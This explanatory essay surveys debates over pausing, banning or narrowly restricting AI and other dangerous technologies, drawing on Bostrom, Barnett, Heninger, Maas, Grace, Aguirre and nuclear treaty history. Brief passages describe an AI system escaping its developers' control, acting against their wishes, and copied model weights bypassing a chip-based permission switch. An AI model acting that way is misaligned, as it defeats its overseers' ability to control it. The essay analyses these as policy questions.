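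The police would find a ban on AI harder to enforce than a ban on easy nuclear weapons. In the glass-and-battery case, they would be looking for the rare person who wants to blow up a city. Under an AI ban, they would also have to catch people who wanted to make money or cure a disease, and who might not believe they were endangering anybody. There would be many more such people, and juries might sympathise with them.

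Bostrom thought that some technologies could be restricted without the restriction spreading to others. He considered it hopeless to give up technological development in general, and thought that succeeding would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favoured giving up certain dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. In his account, control over materials and equipment fails when too many other people need them or already have them. Whether it would fail for AI depends on how little computing AI eventually requires.

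### What the freedom tag was for

Barnett illustrated the police state with a passage from the same paper, in which everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit.

Barnett called the picture nightmarish, and Bostrom evidently meant it to be disturbing. He explained in a note that he had chosen the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. He included the passage to show what very intensive surveillance might look like, and that it might soon be affordable. He calculated that it would cost $140 a year per person, less than 1% of world output. He also warned that despots could use it to prevent rebellion and that a world government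 might end political progress for good. Bostrom does not judge in the paper whether the protection would be worth those dangers.

In the argument over Joy's article, Vinge remarked that some kinds of relinquishment need "nonrelinquished enforcement". The tag would be an example, because a government that used tags to enforce an AI ban would depend on AI to watch several billion people. The software would not have to be anywhere near superintelligent, but the government would have a strong reason to keep improving it.

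### Tyranny or a failed treaty

Belrose gave two reasons for opposing a pause. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on an effective global one. She also thought that if they did, enforcing it would require a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe in her view. She left the detailed case for this second claim to Barnett.

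Astral Codex Ten called the fear of a world dictatorship silly, since treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because signing changes little. Many voters dislike AI, but they would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops and gaming computers. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, added in the same debate that most treaties do some good and that none had yet led to global tyranny. That record is only mildly reassuring, since few treaties have required governments to control something that almost anyone could make at home.

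Barnett had anticipated this reply. He wrote that readers could take his argument either as a reason to think a long pause impossible or as a warning about its consequences. If voters and governments would give up the ban sooner than accept a police state, both tyranny and a lasting ban become much less likely. Supporters of a pause would then get a delay of some years or decades, which many of them would consider well worth having.

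### Years, decades and centuries

During a pause of two or three years, the price of computing would fall by about half. A training run that needed a conspicuous data centre at the start would still need one at the end, so nobody would have to search private homes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, described an even less intrusive kind of pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. No regulator has to enforce this pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He also thought the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle.

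Bostrom was more worried about an open-ended international ban. Strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, so the ban might become permanent, and the enforcement system might turn into a global totalitarian one. If enforcement were lax, work would continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret. He also said a ban might hold until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it any longer. He presented these outcomes as dangers and did not estimate their probabilities.

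A short pause could turn into a long one. Barnett saw no way to prove that a new AI system was safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could make a larger and more sudden advance whenever the pause ended. Each year of waiting would therefore make governments more nervous about ending it. Bostrom thought competition would probably prevent endless postponement if several developers or countries could act independently, and that the risk of endless postponement was greater if one international body controlled the timing.

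The hardware calculation begins to matter for a pause of several decades. Although Barnett talked of a police state, AI Impacts reports that he thought ordinary regulation might last 50 years. Astral Codex Ten used an online forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity, or runaway acceleration, in 2040. Even drastic limits on computing delayed the predicted date only to 2070. The tool can't settle the matter, because its answer depends on the trends its designers built into it, but a 30-year delay is close to what the price trend alone would suggest.

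The price trend is a poor guide over centuries. If prices halved every two and a half years for a hundred years, computing would become about a trillion times cheaper, and nobody knows whether that is physically possible. The argument has to rest instead on the brain, which shows that a small, low-powered device can be intelligent. If engineers can build something comparable, a ban lasting several centuries would eventually have to deal with it, even if progress were slow.

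Political predictions also become less reliable over such a period. Barnett worried that people living under a very long pause might come to see technological stagnation as natural and desirable. If they did, few would want to build advanced AI and the ban would need less policing, though a single determined group could still break it.

### Slowing the trends

The main reply to Barnett is that a ban would not have to cover personal computers if the trends that would make them dangerous also slowed. AI Impacts expects training methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. If chip prices also fell more slowly, the authorities could keep monitoring only a limited number of large data centres.

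Chip progress is unlikely to slow enough by itself. According to Barnett, computing has been getting cheaper since 1945, and AI companies bought few of the chips for most of that time. Makers of phones, games and scientific equipment would still want better chips after an AI ban, so governments would probably have to limit chip development, for example by capping the performance of new chips. A commenter on Barnett's essay expected governments to start by banning huge concentrations of chips. By the time better training methods made smaller machines dangerous, they would probably have halted hardware development too. Restrictions on personal computers could then wait a long time.

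This would avoid the police state, or at least postpone it, because the authorities would inspect chip factories and data centres instead of billions of people. But Barnett would still be partly right, since the ban would widen to cover the chip industry. People could keep the computers they had, but everyone who hoped for better ones would lose out to some extent. How much they lost would depend on whether governments could hold back the chips that train AI without also holding back those in phones and hospital scanners.

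## The view that one field can stop while the rest continue

American companies did not finish any nuclear plant begun after 1978 until 2023. Regulators had added requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, while other industries went on growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this gap was coming might have guessed that it would be caused by a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, thought that people who expect a long AI ban to end in tyranny or collapse were making the same mistake, and that predictions about AI should give more weight to this "boring future".

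He thought governments could stop a frightening new field without disrupting the rest of society, and he gave enough history to make that intuition plausible. But he did not think such bans were easy to achieve. Most technologies never face one, and the bans that work take a concerted effort. He also granted that nuclear regulation had probably slowed American growth.

The intuition is partly about how much the economy needs AI. Heninger suspected that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate software because they live among software companies, much as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars. The information sector, which includes traditional media, accounts for only 5.5% of American output. But that figure doesn't measure how much other sectors rely on this one. Electricity companies also produce a small share of output, but most businesses would stop without them.

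### Why a suppressed field might stay suppressed

Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such clusters are hard to build because they need educated people, capital, the rule of law, a chance to profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. Heninger therefore expected that when regulation destroys a cluster, the work usually does not move to another country. Countries that flout international rules tend not to attract innovators. If he is right, strict laws in a few places could halt a field worldwide without a world government.

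How well this applies to AI depends on how many clusters already exist. In the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about a government restraining companies inside its own borders than about the United States and China restraining each other. If US regulators shut down the country's AI industry, its engineers might well stay, but Chinese laboratories could carry on without them. Heninger's argument then requires both governments to regulate, which is harder than having one do so but much easier than getting every country to agree.

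Heninger also thought it easier to prevent an invention than to stop one from spreading, because imitators already know that the invention works and can use existing designs and skills. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only two developed them independently. A ban is therefore most likely to work before anyone has built the technology. But AI developers advance in steps, so a ban on the next system would begin when many people already knew how to build the previous one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit several broad kinds of research, and acknowledges in its notes that this is difficult when the know-how has already spread through the private sector.

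Heninger expected training methods to improve more slowly during a pause. Carlsmith lends this some support, pointing out that researchers would also have less computing power for experiments. But he adds that AI systems able to do research could speed up the improvement. If a pause stopped new models but let companies use existing ones for research, the loss of human talent might matter less than Heninger supposed.

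Heninger doubted that Barnett's police state would last a thousand years any more easily than ordinary regulation would. An institution survives that long only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, and a police state will not maintain itself once its own elite stops believing in it. A weak institution that people believe in may therefore outlive a powerful one. Heninger gave the Soviet Union as an example, though he admitted that this account of its collapse was oversimplified.

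This is a good reason to doubt that a police state would last, but it does not show that milder rules would be enough. Most norms can survive some violations, as the norm against theft does. If a single illegal training run could supply the whole world with dangerous AI, as Barnett feared, a ban would fail even if nearly everyone accepted it.

### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collected about 160 candidate historical cases in which people delayed a technology, refrained from it or abandoned it after development. He gave the cases subjective scores for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to general AI. He published the list while it was still in progress, invited comments, and said many of the cases still needed much more investigation.

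Maas described some of the cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and the reasons behind them vary a great deal.

| Reason | Example | Did somebody decide against the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for 5,000 years | No |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed | Not the government |
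| Taste | Early electric cars, which lost buyers to more "masculine" petrol cars | Only individual buyers |
| Earlier investment in a rival method | Neural networks, after money and attention went to symbolic AI | No |
| Bureaucratic infighting | The early Soviet long-range missile force | Not as a policy |
| Government decree | Firearms in Japan, for 250 years | Yes |
| Concern about risk, or treaty commitments | Exotic American systems for delivering nuclear weapons | Yes |

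Only the last two rows are clear cases of relinquishment. The others are evidence that useful technologies can go unused for a long time, as the wheel did in Mexico, but a legislature cannot make people overlook an idea. The sawmills offer supporters of a ban more encouragement, since the mere belief that a law prohibited them apparently deterred investors for centuries.

Maas argued that people overestimate how inevitable technologies are. They remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. When a government rejects a promising technology because of its risks, later observers may also assume that the technology would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas concluded that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would predict from rational self-interest and often better than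 people expected at the time.

He is probably right that histories leave out many cases of restraint. But he went looking for restraint, so his list can't show how common it is. For that he would need a comparable list of tempting technologies that governments tried and failed to stop. A commenter on Heninger's essay made a similar complaint, naming alcohol, illegal drugs, online piracy and China's failed attempt to keep silk production to itself. The commenter noticed that people can carry out all of these activities with limited resources and without attracting much attention, which is not true of making nuclear weapons.

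Maas thought some past technologies were easier to restrain because they needed a long development programme with no profitable uses along the way, because one institution controlled the work, or because the public disliked them. He judged these conditions weak or absent in AI.

### Grace on races

Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people too readily describe AI development as an arms race. In an arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does, though both would be better off if neither built any. Grace illustrated this with a game in which building costs one unit and a player who builds more than the rival takes ten units from them. In a second version, the "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. In a third, the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise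 leads back to the arms race. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

A sensible player never builds in the suicide race, but in the third game should do whatever the rival does. If the rival builds, the player loses six units by building and ten by refraining. If the rival refrains, the player loses one unit by building and nothing by refraining. It is therefore in each player's interest to keep a promise to refrain, provided that each expects the other to keep it too. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the stag only if they all take part, and warns that a country convinced its rival will cheat may bring about the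 race it fears.

With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. Many people who worry about AI put the chance well below 45%, so for them these payoffs still produce an arms race. But Grace scored extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit drops to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. Her point was that the incentive to race depends on the payoffs, so nobody can assume it exists.

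Governments may also misjudge the danger. A government that puts the risk at 1% will see an arms race even if the true risk is 50%. Carlsmith makes the same point about a participant who does not take the danger seriously at all and so would rush ahead whatever the others did.

Grace also thought that coordination does not require a world government or even a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Countries with different cultures have adopted similar rules on human cloning without an explicit agreement, apparently because they shared concerns or influenced one another. If AI is dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information might do much to discourage people from building it. She also doubted that economic pressure is as strong as people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried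 to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

In reply to the common objection that regulators would not understand AI well enough to slow it down, Grace argued that slowing a broad area of activity takes little understanding, since ignorant regulation does it all the time, usually by accident. This makes a slowdown more feasible, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop only one field, because a clumsy rule is also likely to slow harmless work nearby. A regulator who wants to spare that work needs to understand how it differs from the dangerous work.

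### Restraint or lack of demand

Some of the technologies on these lists may have been abandoned because nobody wanted them, rather than because anyone restrained them. Early electric cars had a short range, which could explain why buyers preferred petrol cars even if ideas about masculinity played no part. Maas himself accepted that some projects ended because officials thought them too costly, unworkable or redundant.

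AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, for which Heninger wrote case studies, tried to exclude such cases by definition. It looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, then estimated the value forgone in each case. The definition is demanding because it excludes anyone who held back to protect themselves. A government that feared its own AI would have self-protection as an additional reason to stop.

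In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) reviewed Heninger's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The value at stake was hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but most of it would have gone to society as a whole, and no single company or official could have collected it. Korzekwa was therefore unsure whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

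The objection has limits, because restriction can make a technology unprofitable. Industries usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition interrupted this learning in nuclear power, so plants stayed expensive and fewer companies wanted them. Someone looking only at today's prices might conclude that demand had always been weak. Comparing countries is one way to separate the two explanations. When a technology flourishes in one country and a similar neighbour forbids it, as with nuclear power in France and Italy, lack of demand is a poor explanation for why the neighbour doesn't use it.

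Korzekwa also explains why officials delay valuable technologies. The public blames a regulator who approves something harmful, but gives little credit for approving a good product and rarely notices when the regulator rejects one. An AI regulator might be just as cautious, but would face companies with much more to gain. Korzekwa expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of geoengineering or nuclear power, and noted that Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

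### Where AI differs

Heninger named three ways in which AI differs from the technologies on his list, and thought that none of them made regulation impossible.

AI researchers can work remotely more easily than most inventors. Heninger answered that governments can apply the law where the researchers live as well as where the work takes place, and that American law reaches especially far. He cited the football officials whom Swiss police arrested at the request of the United States. Those arrests depended on Swiss cooperation, which the United States could not expect from a rival sheltering the researchers for its own benefit.

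AI is also software, so people can copy a finished system cheaply. Heninger replied that most proposed rules apply to the hardware needed for training, which is expensive and comes from a few suppliers. This answer holds as long as nobody has trained a dangerous system, but running a model takes far less equipment than training one. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes letting people keep using today's models, but if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running it. The plan also restricts research that would make AI more capable or help developers spread training across many sites, so even a regime built around hardware would have to regulate some research.

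The most important difference is the size of the reward. *Human level AI is not inevitable* notes that anyone who wants to stop is usually told the technology is "just too useful not to build". Heninger answered that policymakers don't know this. They know only that somebody is telling them so, and promoters of other technologies have made similar promises. In the discussion below his essay, a defender of this view guessed that governments expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to annual growth, not 20, and pointed out that a British government strategy mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times.

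This may have been a fair description of governments in 2023, but it is a weak basis for a lasting ban. A government would ban AI as a danger only if it believed AI was extremely powerful, and the same evidence would suggest that AI was extremely valuable. Doubt about AI's promises therefore makes a ban easier to tolerate but harder to justify. Another commenter noted that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build, and longer to pay for itself, whereas a company can train and release an AI system within a year. Politicians could therefore see much sooner what they were giving up by banning AI.

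Heninger's evidence comes mostly from pauses of about 50 years, so it is a weak guide to a time when many people could afford the necessary computing power. One commenter also thought history a poor guide, but because cheap AI would soon let governments police large areas with autonomous drones and enforce bans that had been impossible before. A ban might then last, but that future would hardly be the boring one Heninger had in mind.

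A ban on AI may also have to meet a higher standard than past bans did. The harm that people feared from nuclear power grew roughly with the number of plants, so a country that prevented most of them avoided most of the danger. Korzekwa warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough. Inspectors might also have trouble finding that system. They can easily recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

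## The view that only narrow, specific dangers should be given up

Even a ban on a single field stops a lot of harmless work. Kurzweil wanted to avoid this by forbidding only the dangerous designs. Biotechnology, for example, had already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling every bioengineered treatment because somebody might misuse the same techniques.

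He also thought broad bans would be dangerous. If society abandoned a whole field, he expected the work to continue underground, without ethics or regulation, until only terrorists and other irresponsible people had the expertise.

People can also break a narrow ban in secret, but fewer have a reason to. If the law forbids only machines that replicate in the wild, somebody who wants to make medicines with nanotechnology can do so openly. The police then have fewer suspects, and many law-abiding researchers know enough to help the police. A narrow ban works this way only if the permitted designs are nearly as useful as the forbidden ones.

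### Replicators that need outside instructions

In Kurzweil's two nanotechnology examples, the permitted designs were about as useful as the prohibited ones. The Foresight Institute drew up its guidelines after a 1999 workshop in California. A later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build a copy of itself. Manufacturers would lose little by giving up such devices, because they could combine specialised molecular tools in a factory instead, and a tool removed from the factory would do nothing.

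Kurzweil's other example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A central computer sends a replicator its instructions one at a time, and the replicator carries out each step without storing the plan, so copying stops if the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, called the design "inherently safe" because the machines can't function on their own. It also makes them smaller and simpler, and lets the operator switch them quickly to a new product, so engineers might choose it even if they didn't care about safety. Kurzweil proposed banning replicators that carry their own instructions. He noted that the broadcast design isn't possible in biology, since living things carry their instructions in their DNA.

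These rules would restrain only people willing to follow them. Jacobstein admitted that a sophisticated terrorist group could, with considerable difficulty, turn a controlled system into an autonomous one. He also warned that people would ignore guidelines they found too restrictive. Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, so even his mild form of relinquishment involved some of the monitoring that critics fear from a broad ban.

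### More's rejection of relinquishment

The philosopher Max More was much harsher about Joy's proposal. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

He thought relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop even the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He also thought it was appalling because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because it is familiar. He wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be right even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. He valued knowledge and progress above mere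 survival, so evidence about risk could not settle this part of his disagreement with Joy.

More accepted that engineers might voluntarily avoid an inherently dangerous method when a safer one was available, but he expected less cautious developers to refuse to do even that. He argued that a partial ban would disarm only responsible people, so open societies should quickly develop the most advanced technologies, along with defences.

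This is a reasonable response to an enemy's weapons. A country that fears designer pathogens may be safer if its own biologists understand them. But it works poorly against an AI system that escapes its developers' control, because a responsible country that builds the system first is also the first to face the danger. More did want people to think about ways to limit runaway AI, but in 2000 he thought the prospect of AI was, if anything, receding.

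### Developing protection first

Differential technology development is more selective than More's policy. Its supporters would speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros, which suggests that safety features work better when designers include them from the start. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing the technology itself. For example, cryptographers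 are developing encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which may eventually break nearly all current methods. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. Researchers have proposed vaccinating wild animals with self-spreading viruses, but a virus-free vaccine could protect the animals without the risk of an engineered virus spreading out of control.

Supporters of this policy can also support bans. Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper that delaying or even halting technologies that increase risk may help. They offered the policy as an aid to wider regulation, not a replacement for it.

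Protection has a large advantage over prohibition because it doesn't require everyone to agree. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each build something harmful, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 laboratories it is 92%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps when the project is a vaccine or a better lock. If 20 funders each have only a 5% chance of seeing the value of a good project, it will probably still get funded.

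But funders must be able to tell which projects are protective, and people have often been wrong about this. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such predictions are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the enormous energy of nuclear reactions, and harder for general-purpose technologies.

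AI shows how much the classification can change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it might help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it there now, although he thinks AI may prove essential for defence. Research into making AI safe is easier to classify. Sandberg considers such research the most plausible way to avoid disaster, given how much people want AI.

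### Keeping AI tools and barring superhuman AI

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants both safety research and a ban on some AI systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence. He would bar systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or has it only to a limited degree. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but not general, and a program that answers difficult questions on any subject but never acts, which is general and intelligent but not autonomous.

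He proposed several measures to enforce this line:

- No model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. That speed would take roughly 100,000 of the specialised AI chips common in 2025.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face ordinary liability.
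- Regulators would license more capable systems only after seeing evidence of their safety, and would demand the strongest guarantees before anyone began building the most capable ones.

Aguirre thought society might lose "surprisingly little". Biologists and physicists could do their own research with powerful tools, and many of the best scientific models are small. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 took. He granted that cures for many diseases would take longer and called this "a real cost", but argued that people could still build more advanced AI later, once they knew how to do so safely.

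Aguirre's line is harder to maintain than the one between kinds of replicator. A replicator's instructions are a separate part that an engineer can leave out, but autonomy, generality and intelligence tend to grow together. Aguirre acknowledges this, and says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A user might only need a short program that repeatedly prompts a passive system for the next step and carries it out. Companies also have a commercial reason to cross the line, and Aguirre noted that they were already putting vast resources into autonomous systems.

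One of his technical proposals does resemble Merkle's. Chips could run an AI model for only a limited time before they needed new permission, so an authority could switch the model off by withholding permission. But a replicator under the broadcast architecture doesn't hold its own plan, whereas the weights of an AI model contain everything needed to run it. Anyone who copied the weights onto chips without this restriction could run the model without permission.

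### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter that month.

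Many signatories wanted to keep other kinds of AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several who hoped for AI tools in medicine and science. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". But the signatories set no end date, so if scientists failed to agree for more than ten years, the prohibition would be an indefinite pause by Matthew Barnett's definition.

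Hardin defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than being substantially better at all of them, so the choice of definition could determine whether a system was legal. Either definition describes a finished system, so to stop developers from building one, a regulator would need a rule that inspectors could apply before training was complete.

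### Where the line could go

Lawmakers could restrict how people use AI, what it can do, how much computation goes into it, what researchers study, or who may build it.

| Where the line falls | What it spares | What slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | All development, and every use the law does not restrict | A dangerous system that nobody has yet put to a forbidden use |
| Capability | Weak, narrow or passive systems | Abilities that testers miss or users add later |
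| Size of the training run | Small models, however useful | Small models, however dangerous |
| Research topic | Work on existing methods and specialised products | Secret work, and useful ideas from neighbouring fields |
| Who may do it | Frontier development by an approved organisation | Secret rivals, and the approved organisation's own mistakes |

The European Union's AI Act restricts AI mainly according to how it is used. It prohibits some applications, regulates risky ones and leaves most others alone. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI and does not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Rules about use work best when a person chooses to do harm, but if an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, nobody has chosen the forbidden use.

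A capability limit is aimed more directly at the danger. The prohibition on superintelligence would be one, and OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested another, a limit on how well a model predicts text. But a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A developer might discover only after training a model that it had exceeded the limit. By then the developer would have spent a great deal of money and would want to use the model, which could also be stolen. Regulators would also need to look beyond general ability. For example, Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

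Inspectors can check the size of a training run in advance, but nobody knows what size is dangerous. Aguirre would set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, while MIRI's draft treaty would set it at 10^24. AlphaFold would be legal under either plan. It used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and Aguirre's limit was larger than any training run at the time, so AlphaFold must have used less than 10^22 FLOP. But Aguirre's limit might allow too much, since some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 needed less than a tenth of that computation.

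Restrictions on research topics could stop people from evading a size limit by inventing better methods. They are also furthest from what Kurzweil wanted, because they limit the pursuit of knowledge instead of particular designs. The MIRI team would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but inspectors would still have to decide whether a method that improved driving software could also improve a general system.

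The last option is to let only one organisation do the dangerous work. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path*, a plan to put all frontier development under a single international body. He supports it but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan. The ban on everyone else would not protect against a serious mistake by that body.

Lawmakers can combine these lines, as Aguirre does with his computation cap and his rules on capability. Each added test can close a gap that dangerous projects might use, but it also makes the restriction less narrow, because harmless projects have to pass it too.

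### Whether defence would come in time

Kurzweil took some comfort from how society had handled computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but antivirus software kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computing. He expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that this is why people release so many of them and respond so casually. He argued that society would fight a lethal replicator far harder. He was probably right about the effort, but antivirus companies could learn from one outbreak before the next, and that might not be possible with a sufficiently lethal replicator.

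The MIRI team thinks defence would be inadequate against advanced AI. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. In other cases, defenders might lose at first but win eventually. For example, engineers may one day be able to secure all critical computer systems, but AI capable of attacking them would probably exist before they had finished. A superintelligence might also invent new weapons or methods of manipulation, and the team thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

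This objection is strong against relying on defence alone, but weaker against differential technology development, whose supporters can delay the attacking technology until the defence is ready. Spending more to speed up the defence may not be enough. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought a technology forward by perhaps a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers know what kind of attack to expect, but people preparing for a superintelligence would have to defend against things nobody has thought of, so they could not say how long the delay should be.

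MIRI's prediction is speculative, since no superintelligence exists to test it. But anyone who relies on defences against superintelligence has to predict the opposite, that defenders could cope with everything it might invent. Aguirre's plan requires neither prediction, because he would bar superintelligence and defenders would face only tools. He was not certain that people could manage even those.

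## Past limits on weapons

For about a century, governments have banned particular weapons while allowing related civilian technology. Nearly all weapons technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Weapons treaties therefore provide some evidence of whether a targeted restriction can stay narrow or has to spread into every industry that uses the same materials and skills.

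### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan was the first serious plan to control nuclear weapons, and the broadest. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled uranium and other raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Countries could still have used nuclear energy.

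The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, some of which try to explain this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The rejection is not evidence that international control would have worked badly, because nobody tried it. But countries give up more when they join a broader system of control.

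Countries began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons and could keep them, but they promised to negotiate about disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any. These members could still build nuclear power stations and even enrich uranium, as long as they admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

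Allowing enrichment was risky because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) quotes a senior American official who argued in 1967 that intelligence services could often locate a nuclear facility but usually needed inspectors to learn what happened inside.

The limit on new nuclear states has held fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), counts nine today. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason the limit has held. Sandberg thinks that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has depended more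 on political pressure than on law.

Limits on the size of nuclear arsenals have worked less well. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

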